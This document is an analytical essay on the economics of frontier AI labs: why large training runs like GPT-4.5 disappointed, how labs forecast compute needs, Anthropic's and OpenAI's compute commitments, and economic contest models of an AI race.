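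Poor sales are most worrying for anyone planning a larger run when they result from weak gains in quality, because the next model may disappoint too. Behemoth is the clearest example. xAI's Grok 4 may be another, since Transformer reports that it had more pretraining than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than smaller competitors. However, a model can be weak because of poor design rather than a limit to scaling, so one weak model doesn't show that all larger ones will be weak.

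A model that is too expensive to serve one year may be affordable two years later, as chips and software improve. Those improvements would have come too late for GPT-4.5. OpenAI was so short of chips at the launch that for the first week it limited the model in ChatGPT to subscribers paying $200 a month, though developers could use it through the API immediately. The chips serving GPT-4.5 also could not be used for research or to serve a cheaper model.

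Whether a release is badly timed depends on what rivals do while the lab trains and tests the model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's final training run probably ended in September 2024, five months before its release. By the time it came out, OpenAI was selling o3-mini, DeepSeek had released its R1 reasoning model, and Anthropic had launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same week. Anthropic also announced a larger model in 2024, Claude 3.5 Opus, that still had not been released in May 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model*. The reasons for that delay aren't public.

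If a model fails to meet release standards, its developer may lose the whole investment or only get the return later. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 for weeks after the US government raised cybersecurity concerns, as Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. It released the model in July 2026, and the company's sales to businesses jumped that month. In August, OpenAI expanded safety testing of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It started selling that model in September, at first only to businesses. More capable models are more likely to raise such concerns, so a bigger run can increase both a model's value and the chance that its developer has to hold it back.

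### What a lab can recover from an unsold model

A model that is too expensive to sell can still be used to train smaller ones. The large model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. A small model trained to match those probabilities learns more from each example than it would from only the token that actually followed. The lab pays for this use of the large model during training, not each time a customer asks a question, so a high serving cost matters less.

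A large model also has to be good to return much value as a teacher for smaller models. Meta used Behemoth as a teacher to train Scout and Maverick. Patel and colleagues say that this let the smaller models avoid some of Behemoth's design flaws, but that its limitations still held them back and neither was the best for its size.

It is harder to put a monetary value on lessons for later runs. GPT-4.5 was too big for a single cluster of chips, so OpenAI had to learn to train across several. The team also found that good data had become scarcer than computing power, according to a summary by Weights & Biases, an AI software company. OpenAI tested the model's progress on internal code that it believed the model had never seen, but Patel and colleagues report that parts of that code came from public sources, so some of what had looked like better generalisation was memorised text.

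The lessons from a training run that sold poorly could be worth as much as the run cost. If lessons from GPT-4.5 made OpenAI's $8.3 billion of research compute in 2025 5% more productive, the gain would be about $415 million, slightly more than the central estimate of the cost of GPT-4.5's final run. But a lab can describe any failure as a useful lesson, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether these lessons made its research more productive.

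### How often large runs fail

Failures are under-reported. A lab has little reason to announce an abandoned run, and outsiders usually learn of one only if the lab had already promised the model or employees talk to reporters. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute for work other than final training runs, a category in which Denain and Wu include models that were never released. A tenth of that could have paid for another run on the scale of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI could have abandoned without the public hearing of it.

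The few known cases can't give a failure rate because the total number of large runs is unknown, and so is the number that labs stopped early. The known failures also come mostly from famous companies with heavily publicised models.

### Whether the large models of 2026 reversed the lesson

The models of 2026 are evidence against the conclusion many people drew after GPT-4.5, that bigger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model partly to a major investment in pretraining and reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. But OpenAI also credits reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, so the result doesn't show how much the extra pretraining contributed.

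Customers have also shown they will pay for top models. Most of what Ramp's customers spent on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in October went to Astra and three other top lines. The evidence for Anthropic's Claude Mythos is weaker. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) notes that Anthropic restricted its release, so low sales wouldn't mean low demand. Anthropic also hasn't published what Mythos cost to train.

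Prices have changed as much as quality. Claude Mythos 5 was the most expensive model in Rolfes's July comparison, but it cost $1.20 per attempt at his typical task, less than a fifth of what GPT-4.5 would have cost. The large models of 2026 show that customers will pay a moderate premium for a much better model, but not that they would pay 15 to 30 times the usual price for one that is only somewhat better, as OpenAI asked them to in 2025.

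## How a lab decides how much compute to buy in advance

Building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years, Amodei told Patel, so the orders a lab signs at the start of 2026 largely determine how much compute it has in 2027. By then the lab may have far more or far fewer customers than it expected.

A lab that ordered too little compute can try to rent more at short notice for a higher price, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. If none is available, it has to turn customers away or take chips from its researchers. A lab that ordered too much usually still has to pay for what it doesn't use.

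### Profit and loss as forecasting errors

Amodei's example of a lab that splits its compute evenly between customers and research also shows what happens when the forecast is wrong. With $100 billion of compute a year, the lab expects $150 billion of revenue and $50 billion of profit. Once the capacity arrives, the lab can change only how it divides that capacity between the two uses. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

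| Compute that customers need | Revenue | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 80 | −40 |
| 33 | 100 | 67 | 0 |
| 50 (as forecast) | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 210 | 30 | 110 |

Each dollar of compute that a lab moves from research to serving customers brings in three dollars of revenue at no extra cost, so profit changes quickly with demand. If a lab expected too many customers, it loses money but has plenty of compute for its next model. When demand is higher than expected, the lab makes a large profit, but its research suffers because less compute is left for it.

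Amodei concluded that a lab makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. This is slightly overstated, since in his own example a lab with a perfect forecast still earns $50 billion. Forecasting errors explain why profit differs from the plan, and why he doesn't expect a single moment when labs stop investing and start earning. He had told investors that Anthropic would be profitable from 2028, and told Patel that it could happen in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough.

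In the second quarter of 2026, demand was far above Anthropic's forecast and the company made an operating profit, as Amodei's example predicts. Demand exceeded the forecast by even more in the third quarter, but Anthropic made a loss. According to Rijo, the company blamed both expensive short-term compute and the charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion, so the compute alone didn't cause the loss. Still, a lab that can rent more capacity when demand exceeds its forecast will give up some of the profit Amodei's example predicts in order to serve more customers and do more research.

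### When a wrong forecast means bankruptcy

Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A lab that trusted the trend could order $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027. Amodei assumed that such an order would run for five years, committing the lab to spend $5 trillion. He said "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" if revenue came to only $800 billion.

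The lab in this example commits all its expected revenue to compute, so any shortfall in revenue would cause a loss. The lab with $100 billion of compute could earn a third less than expected before making a loss. However, an $800 billion business growing tenfold a year would reach $1 trillion in about five weeks. A shortfall of that size would therefore bankrupt the lab only if growth had slowed sharply, or if nobody would lend it money while it waited.

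Amodei's other cases are more convincing. If revenue grows fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it reaches $250 billion at the end of 2027, and the lab is $750 billion a year short. If the growth comes a year late, revenue is $100 billion. Errors in a growth rate compound, so a lab that is wrong by a factor of two each year is wrong by a factor of four after two years. Even at Anthropic's best quarterly ratio of revenue to compute spending, 2.08, revenue would not cover the compute bill if it came in below about half the forecast.

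Amodei said that Anthropic had bought enough compute for strong growth, but not enough for growth to continue at tenfold a year. He considered this approach safer for Anthropic than for some rivals, because its business customers are less fickle than consumers and its higher margins leave more room for error. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026), he also accused unnamed competitors of spending without understanding the risks.

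Revenue then grew faster than the trend he had declined to rely on. Growing tenfold a year from $10 billion would have brought Anthropic to about $68 billion by the end of October 2026, and Sacra's estimate for that date is $80 billion. The company ran short of compute and paid perhaps $1.7 billion extra for short-term capacity in the third quarter, and it may also have lost sales. Those losses were modest compared with the bankruptcy that a larger order could have caused.

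### Patel's objection

Amodei expects that within a few years AI will be equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center", a vast number of AI systems as capable as leading human experts. Patel objected that anyone who believes this should buy far more compute. Employers pay around $50 trillion a year in wages, so he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run these systems. He argued that if established companies were slow to use them, the systems could start their own companies or work on improving AI.

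Amodei said he was much surer about the technology than about when it would earn money. He thought trillions of dollars of revenue might follow within one or two years, or conceivably five. AI might quickly discover new medicines, for example, but companies would still have to test them, get them approved and manufacture them. He added that the world couldn't produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027 even if a lab ordered it.

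He also thought the industry as a whole was already building about as much as Patel wanted. By his rough estimate, it was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, and the yearly additions were tripling, so it would add about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year.

Patel's argument works if very capable AI can start paying for itself within months, without waiting for hospitals, banks or regulators. Otherwise Amodei's caution is reasonable even for someone who shares his view of the technology, because a lab can't pay a supplier in 2027 with income that arrives in 2029. A lab could order more if investors agreed to cover its costs until then, but the investors would take on the risk that the income arrives late.

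### Why research spending might follow revenue

Patel also asked why a lab would use only half of its compute for research if research was going well. Amodei answered that the returns are logarithmic. Raising the research budget from $50 billion to $70 billion multiplies it by only 1.4, so the model improves little. He thought the extra $20 billion might do more good spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

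The same assumption gives a simple rule for the size of the budget. Suppose a lab expects gross profit of G, and an extra dollar of training spending T adds aG/T to it, where a measures how much customers reward a better model. The second dollar then adds a little less than the first. The lab should keep spending until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar:

aG/T = 1, so T = aG

So the best training budget is a fixed share, a, of expected gross profit. If the business doubles, the budget should double too, because the same improvement is worth twice as much.

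To find a, the lab can estimate how much its gross profit, G, would rise if it tripled its training spending. The gains from all the extra dollars add up to a × ln 3 × G, or about 1.1 × aG. If tripling adds 20% of G, a is 0.20 / 1.10, or about 18%. A lab that expects $100 billion of gross profit should then spend about $18 billion on training.

| Gain in gross profit from tripling training spending | Best share of gross profit to spend on training |
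|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 55% | 50% |
| 100% | 91% |

In Amodei's example, a lab makes $100 billion of gross profit and spends $50 billion on training. If each tripling of training spending adds the same amount of gross profit, $50 billion is the right budget only if a tripling would raise gross profit by 55%. In that case, spending another $20 billion on training would add only about $17 billion of gross profit, which supports his view that the lab should spend that money on something else.

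Anthropic spent a similar share of its gross profit on R&D compute. Its total compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. R&D compute was therefore between $4.4 billion (half the bill) and $6.5 billion (the bill minus the cost of serving customers), or 40% to 60% of the roughly $11 billion of gross profit Anthropic earned in those months. The share would be lower if measured against the larger profits it expected from the models this research produced.

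OpenAI spent about $15 billion on R&D in 2025, more than three times its gross profit. By this rule, that budget makes sense only if OpenAI expected later gross profit of about $30 billion, with a at 50%, or more than $80 billion, with a at 18%. Under the rule, current revenue therefore affects spending only by shaping expectations of later profit.

It also assumes that each improvement is worth a little less than the one before. That assumption fails if customers pay much more once a model crosses some threshold, such as being reliable enough to work unsupervised. Suppose the lab with $100 billion of gross profit and a best budget of $18 billion could instead spend $50 billion on a run that might cross a threshold and double its gross profit. The extra $32 billion would bring in about $18 billion through ordinary improvement, so the larger run is worthwhile if the chance of crossing the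 threshold is better than about 14%.

A lab can also have reason to spend more than the rule implies if it is rewarded for having the best model, regardless of how good that model is in absolute terms, or if AI speeds up AI research, because a better model then makes every later research dollar more productive. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. If it does, the returns to research may fall more slowly than a logarithm implies.

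### How much inference capacity to order

A lab buying compute in advance is like a newspaper seller, who has to order copies before knowing how many customers will come. Economists' standard rule for such decisions compares the loss from ordering one unit too few with the loss from ordering one too many. In Amodei's example, $1 of inference compute earns $3 of revenue, so a lab loses $2 of gross profit for each dollar of compute it is short and $1 for each dollar of compute that sits idle.

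Let p be the probability that the lab has enough capacity for all its customers. The last dollar of capacity gains $2 with probability 1 − p and loses $1 with probability p. The lab should stop ordering when these balance:

2 × (1 − p) = p, so p = 2/3

A lab should order enough compute to have a two-thirds chance of meeting demand, which means ordering more than its median forecast. How much more depends on how uncertain the forecast is. The table assumes that demand follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a one-in-six chance of being less than half the median forecast and a one-in-six chance of being more than double it.

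| Situation | Loss per missing dollar | Loss per idle dollar | Probability of meeting demand | Capacity relative to median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $2.00 | $1.00 | 67% | 1.35 |
| Researchers get 50 cents of value from each idle dollar | $2.00 | $0.50 | 80% | 1.79 |
| The lab can rent missing capacity at a 50% markup | $0.50 | $1.00 | 33% | 0.74 |
| Each extra dollar also adds $1 of expected bankruptcy losses | $2.00 | $1.00 | 33% | 0.74 |

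Researchers can usually use capacity that customers don't, which is a reason for a lab to order more. Another is that customers it can't serve may leave for good, in which case the lab loses much more than $2 for each dollar of compute it lacks. A lab can order less if it can rely on the short-term market to cover a shortage. Anthropic found $5.0 billion of short-term compute in one quarter, but it may not always be able to.

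The risk of bankruptcy reduces how much compute a lab should buy, because bankruptcy would destroy all the lab's future profits, not just one year's. Suppose a lab's future is worth $1 trillion to its owners, and every extra $1 billion of capacity raises the chance of bankruptcy by a tenth of a percentage point. Each extra $1 billion of capacity then adds an expected loss of $1 billion, as much as the capacity costs. The lab should cut its order by almost half compared with the basic case.

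EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Amodei described an even more cautious policy in December 2025. Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand is lower than expected. Under the table's assumptions, demand at the 10th percentile is 0.41 times the median forecast.

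If Anthropic ordered only enough inference capacity for that scenario, it would have less than a third of what it would order under the basic rule. But the policy may only mean that Anthropic must be able to afford its total compute bill in that scenario, which is much less restrictive. In Amodei's example, a dollar of compute can support three dollars of revenue. A lab whose total compute bill equals its 10th-percentile revenue could therefore serve about 1.2 times its median demand if it stopped all research. The lab can switch research compute to serving customers when demand is high, though this delays its next model.

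### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Figures for Anthropic's compute commitments in autumn 2026 press reports ranged from $518 billion to $900.9 billion, mostly because the reports counted different things at different times.

| Source, 2026 | Total, $ billion | What it includes | Share described as firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft, September | 518 | Six suppliers | About 80% |
| Leaked draft, October | Over 600, or up to 750 | More cloud suppliers; the higher figure adds deals without a fixed price | Most of the cloud contracts |
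| First public filing, 26 October | 630 | Seven large contracts | 70% |
| Amendment, 2 November | 895.4 | All purchase commitments and leases, including later deals and leases that haven't started | 76% |
| Amendment, 10 November | 900.9 | The same, updated | – |

*Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) breaks the lowest total, $518 billion, into $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for equipment leased through Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and about $20 billion for AMD. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom contracts make up 80% of the total and are the ones Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

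The October draft added as much as $86 billion for the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda. Parekh says the $750 billion headline also included up to $150 billion for deals still under negotiation. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, describes what seems to be the same item differently, as capacity that Anthropic has agreed to buy between 2028 and 2031 at a cost it can only estimate. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added this estimate to $417 billion of contracts, evidently not all of them, to get a total of $542 billion to $567 billion.

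Tully found that $441 billion, or 70%, of the seven largest contracts could not be cancelled. That amount had risen since September, but its share had fallen because Anthropic had added more flexible contracts. The November total is larger still because it covers every purchase commitment and lease. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of that total, or 24%, comes from agreements that a party can terminate or that depend on conditions. The conditions include whether suppliers can obtain financing, sites and permits, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments without fixed prices.

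Anthropic can end even its firm contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach. It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft fails to deliver the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds that Anthropic pays these three companies only as they deliver capacity. If a data centre is late, Anthropic is therefore short of compute but doesn't have to pay for chips it can't use. Since delays are common, a lab has some reason to order more than it expects to need.

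Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, xAI's owner, are much more flexible. Anthropic could spend up to $120.5 billion through 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice at the first opportunity, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onwards. The agreements therefore work like an option to keep the capacity if demand stays high, although SpaceX could also withdraw it.

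Anthropic's November amendment gives this payment schedule:

| Period | Commitments, $ billion | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

Anthropic's run-rate revenue of about $80 billion in October already exceeded the first year's payments, though wages and other costs would take most or all of the rest. From late 2027 to 2030, payments average about 1.5 times that run-rate, so Anthropic needs substantial growth, but far less than tenfold a year. After its listing, it also had well over $200 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost three times the first year's commitments.

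Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June 2026, less than a sixth of what it had committed to spend in the first year. The company is trying to narrow this gap by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. The discounts lower its revenue per token, but the contracts make it safer to order compute.

### OpenAI's commitments

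OpenAI has ordered more compute than Anthropic even though it has much less revenue. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), OpenAI had signed contracts worth $730.4 billion by mid-November, compared with $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Both totals count contracts that set only an upper limit at their maximum value. OpenAI's total is about 18 times its annualised third-quarter revenue of $40 billion, while Anthropic's is a little over eight times its October revenue run-rate.

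Oracle accounts for about $300 billion of OpenAI's contracts and Microsoft for $250 billion. Most of the total has no disclosed cancellation terms, and OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus that would reveal them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much OpenAI could postpone or drop if revenue fell short, and they can't easily trace any cuts or delays it has already negotiated. If most of the contracts are flexible, OpenAI may have taken less risk than the total suggests.

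Oracle insisted in November that its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). But money to build the data centres doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will be able to pay to use them. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, sees little near-term contract risk for the large cloud companies (EconoTimes, 2026, *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers*). He thinks smaller companies that mainly rent out compute are more exposed if the shortage eases, because they have borrowed at high cost and depend on continued demand.

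## Models of a race in which the leader takes most of the market

Amodei asked Patel whether a lab would gain much more from buying $1 trillion of compute a year than from buying $300 billion. Patel replied that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. The rule that a lab should spend a fixed share of its expected gross profit on training does not account for competitors' spending. Neither does *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), which calculates the best budget for a monopolist and leaves competition to future work.

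Economists study this kind of rivalry as a contest, a competition in which everyone spends resources trying to win but the reward goes only or mainly to the winner. Lobbying, wars and patent races are standard examples.

### A contest in which spending buys better odds

The best-known model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Suppose n labs compete for a prize worth V, and lab i spends xᵢ. Its chance of winning is

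pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

The exponent r measures how strongly spending affects the odds. If r is 1, a lab that spends twice as much as a rival is twice as likely to win as that rival. If r is 2, it is four times as likely.

The lab wants to maximise its expected winnings minus its spending, pᵢV − xᵢ, so it should keep spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by r pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/xᵢ, which gives the condition

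r pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)V / xᵢ = 1

If the labs are identical, each wins with probability 1/n. Putting that into the condition and solving for spending gives

x = r(n − 1)V / n²

If three labs compete for a prize of $1 trillion and r is 1, each lab spends $222 billion, for a total of $667 billion, or two-thirds of the prize. Each lab has a one-in-three chance of winning, which is worth $333 billion, so its expected profit is $111 billion. If r is 1.5, each lab spends $333 billion, so their total spending equals the prize and their expected profit is zero.

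Rent dissipation is economists' term for the share of the prize that the competitors spend trying to win it. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) states that, for n labs, dissipation is complete once r reaches n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two labs, 1.5 for three and 1.33 for four. The table gives spending per lab in billions of dollars, with the total for all labs in brackets.

| Labs | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
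|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 125 (250) | 250 (500) | 375 (750) |
| 3 | 111 (333) | 222 (667) | 333 (1,000) |
| 4 | 94 (375) | 188 (750) | 250 (1,000) |

Each additional competitor lowers spending per lab but raises total spending until the total equals the full value of the prize. With four labs and r at 1.5, no fixed budget is stable, so the figures in that cell are averages.

Much of this spending only offsets rivals' spending. If three labs that each spend $222 billion all halved their budgets, each would save $111 billion and have the same chance of winning as before. But if only one lab halved its budget, its chance of winning would fall from 33% to 20%, and it would lose $133 billion in expected winnings to save $111 billion.

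The model only partly supports Patel's reply. When *r* is 1, a lab competing for a prize worth *V* against rivals who spend *a* in total should spend √(*aV*) − *a*. If the prize is $1 trillion, the lab should spend $250 billion when its rivals spend $250 billion, $175 billion when they spend $600 billion, and nothing when they spend $1 trillion. So a lab should respond to an increase in its rivals' spending by raising its own only while they are spending less than a quarter of the prize. Beyond that, their spending makes winning so unlikely that the lab should cut back.

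The value of r depends on how much compute improves a model and on how strongly customers respond to the improvement. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance rises with compute raised to a power, and a lab's chance of winning is proportional to its performance, so the exponent plays the role of r. In one illustration the exponent is 0.5, so a lab needs four times the compute to double its performance.

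Customers may respond more than proportionally to differences in capability. Zhang and Zhang set θ at 2.5 in their formula for customers' choices, so doubling a model's capability multiplies its odds of a sale by about 5.7 if prices are equal. With the square-root relationship, r is 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. Three labs would then spend $278 billion each, or 83% of the prize in total. Neither the 2.5 nor the 0.5 comes from data on labs' customers, and small increases in them would move r past 1.5, the level at which three labs make no profit.

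### When the highest spender always wins

In Tullock's contest, the lab that spends the most can still lose. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) defines an all-pay auction as one in which the highest bidder always wins and the losers still pay their bids.

No lab can safely commit to a predictable budget in such a contest. If its rivals knew the figure, one of them would spend slightly more and take the prize. Each lab therefore has to choose its budget partly at random. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, gives the equilibrium, in which the probability that a lab spends no more than a is

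F(a) = (a/V)^(1/(n − 1))

If three labs compete for a $1 trillion prize, each spends $333 billion on average, but less than $250 billion half the time. Their total spending therefore averages $1 trillion, but it varies, and in 48% of such contests it exceeds the prize. An industry could thus lose money overall even if every lab had calculated correctly.

An all-pay auction exaggerates how reliably the developer that spends the most wins. GPT-4.5 was one of the most expensive models of its time to train, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better at programming. The auction describes a market better when all the customers move to the best model, however small its lead.

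Timing also matters because labs announce large compute deals one after another and can react to each other's announcements. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that when contestants move in turn, a few of them are enough to bring total spending close to the value of the prize. In a Tullock contest with only two contestants, though, moving in turn gives the same result as moving at the same time.

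### Races for an earlier breakthrough

In another group of models, from 1979 and 1980, a firm that spends more has an earlier expected date of discovery. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm makes a single payment at the start, which determines its chance of making the discovery in any given month. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) use almost the same set-up, but their firms ignore their own effect on the overall pace of research.

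In Loury's model, each firm spends less when it has more rivals, because it is less likely to win and so more likely to waste an extra dollar. The discovery still comes sooner because more firms are looking. Loury also finds that each firm spends more than is best for society, since it ignores how its spending reduces the others' chances.

Lee and Wilde (1980) reply to Loury in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changing one assumption and reversing his first result. Their firms pay a fixed cost at the start and then a running cost until one of them makes the discovery. With more rivals, the race is likely to end sooner, so a firm has to keep up a higher rate of spending for less time, and each firm therefore chooses a higher rate.

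The following example applies both models to a $1 trillion prize. It ignores interest and fixed costs, and assumes that a lab must quadruple its spending to double its monthly chance of success. It is scaled so that two labs paying as they go each spend $100 billion a year.

| Labs | One payment at the start: spending per lab, $ billion | Expected months to discovery | Paying as they go: spending per lab per year, $ billion | Expected total per lab, $ billion | Expected months to discovery |
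|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 125 | 18 | 100 | 167 | 20 |
| 3 | 111 | 13 | 144 | 133 | 11 |
| 4 | 94 | 10 | 165 | 107 | 8 |

If labs pay at the start, each spends the same as in a Tullock contest with r at 0.5. If they pay as they go, adding a third lab raises each lab's annual spending by 44% but lowers its expected total spending by a fifth. The two models' results therefore differ less than they seem to. Vickers makes the same point, citing the economist Jennifer Reinganum's observation that a firm's total spending can fall even as its rate of spending rises.

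AI labs have both kinds of cost. A multi-year contract that a lab can't cancel resembles Loury's single payment, while researchers' pay and short-term compute resemble Lee and Wilde's running cost. Vickers builds a model with both, in which firms buy laboratories at the start and pay researchers until somebody succeeds. He finds that more rivals could raise or lower each firm's spending, but that spending on both laboratories and researchers would move in the same direction.

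### When a follower gives up

No firm can be ahead in these models, because a firm that has searched for three years without success is no closer to the discovery than one that starts today. Vickers therefore thinks that they are not really models of races.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a patent race in which firms build up experience. In this model, even a tiny head start can drive rivals out. The follower knows that the leader can stay ahead by matching the follower's efforts, so it would be paying for a race it expects to lose. It stays in if it can leapfrog the leader, which means overtaking it without first covering all the same ground.

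Christopher Harris and Vickers reach a similar result for two firms that take turns to spend. Usually one firm dominates and its rival gives up almost immediately. A firm that is further from the finish can still dominate if it values the prize more, is more patient or does research more efficiently. When Vickers adds chance to a race with several stages, the follower continues but with less effort. Firms spend most when they are close together and near the end.

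Discouraged followers spend less, which also limits waste. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that the average total spending by competitors in a contest of several rounds is always less than the value of the prize. The upper limit on this spending approaches the prize's full value as the minimum number of rounds needed to win increases, so a race over many generations of models could still use up most of it.

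Large AI labs have so far shown little sign of giving up when they fall behind. After its Behemoth model failed, Meta spent far more on AI than before. Anthropic had much less revenue than OpenAI in 2025 but overtook it in 2026. These events suggest that followers see ways to leapfrog the leader. Reasoning training gave labs one such way in 2024 and 2025. Distillation helps followers catch up but is less useful for getting ahead.

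Vickers also models a series of races. In his model, fierce competition for customers can make one firm more and more dominant, while milder competition leads to frequent changes of leader. One reason is that a follower gains little from catching up if that starts a price war. The steep price cuts of 2026 could therefore discourage weaker labs from spending on new models, even though competition looks strongest when prices are falling.

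### Whether leaders or challengers spend more

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that an established firm has more reason to spend than a challenger. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 billion a year, but it and a challenger would each earn $40 billion if the challenger entered the market. The monopolist would pay up to $60 billion a year to prevent entry, while the challenger would pay only up to $40 billion a year to enter, so the monopolist would win a bidding contest.

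Reinganum replied in 1983 that the challenger can instead spend more than the established firm when research is uncertain. The established firm already earns a profit, which a breakthrough would replace even if the firm made it itself. By spending a little less, the firm can expect to keep its current profit for longer, while the challenger has no such profit to protect. Reinganum shows that the challenger does spend more when the breakthrough would make the old product worthless.

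Vickers thinks the disagreement also depends on who moves first, and that no single assumption about this is fully satisfactory. He adds a problem for Gilbert and Newbery that seems especially relevant to AI. If a challenger can enter through any one of several inventions, the established firm must win all of them to keep the challenger out. In the example above, blocking two routes would cost the firm $80 billion and protect only $60 billion, so it would do better to let the challenger in.

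Google is the clearest example of an incumbent among the AI labs. A rival's chatbot could take users away from its search engine, which gives Google a reason to spend heavily. But its own chatbot could reduce its revenue from search advertising, which gives it a reason to move slowly. The reason to move slowly weakens once rivals seem likely to attract those users anyway. Google also can't block every route into the market, because challengers have entered through chatbots, programming tools and open-weight models.

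### Models of the AI race

Recent models of the AI race are mostly about how fast labs will go and how much danger they will accept, and less about budgets. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, three labs each choose a constant share of their compute to devote to research on more capable models. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the value of all three.

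If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and each lab's chance of winning depends on when it reaches the end of the period. In the baseline, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other has a 55% chance of winning.

| Case | Research share of compute | Length of period, months | Probability of catastrophe |
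|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule sets every lab's share | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Delay reduces risk in this model because safety research has more time to catch up. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least

N × d + κ(N − 1)π

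N is the number of labs, d is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the labs' total potential gain. With three labs, a monthly discount rate of 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the required reduction is 0.083. Under a common rule it is only 0.0025, because all labs slow down together and none falls behind the others.

Gan assumes that labs will put half their compute into research and chooses κ to produce that share. The 18 months and the 75% probability of catastrophe are also inputs, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 69 months are a result of the model, but they depend on these inputs. The results are very sensitive to κ. Halving it reduces the racing labs' research share to 8%, and doubling it raises the share to the maximum of 95%.

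The model is also a poor guide to how much compute labs buy. In the model, labs' compute doubles every six months whatever they do, and revenue from customers has no effect on their decisions, though real labs can't ignore that revenue. The model is more useful for showing how little a lab can achieve by slowing down on its own. If one lab adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%.

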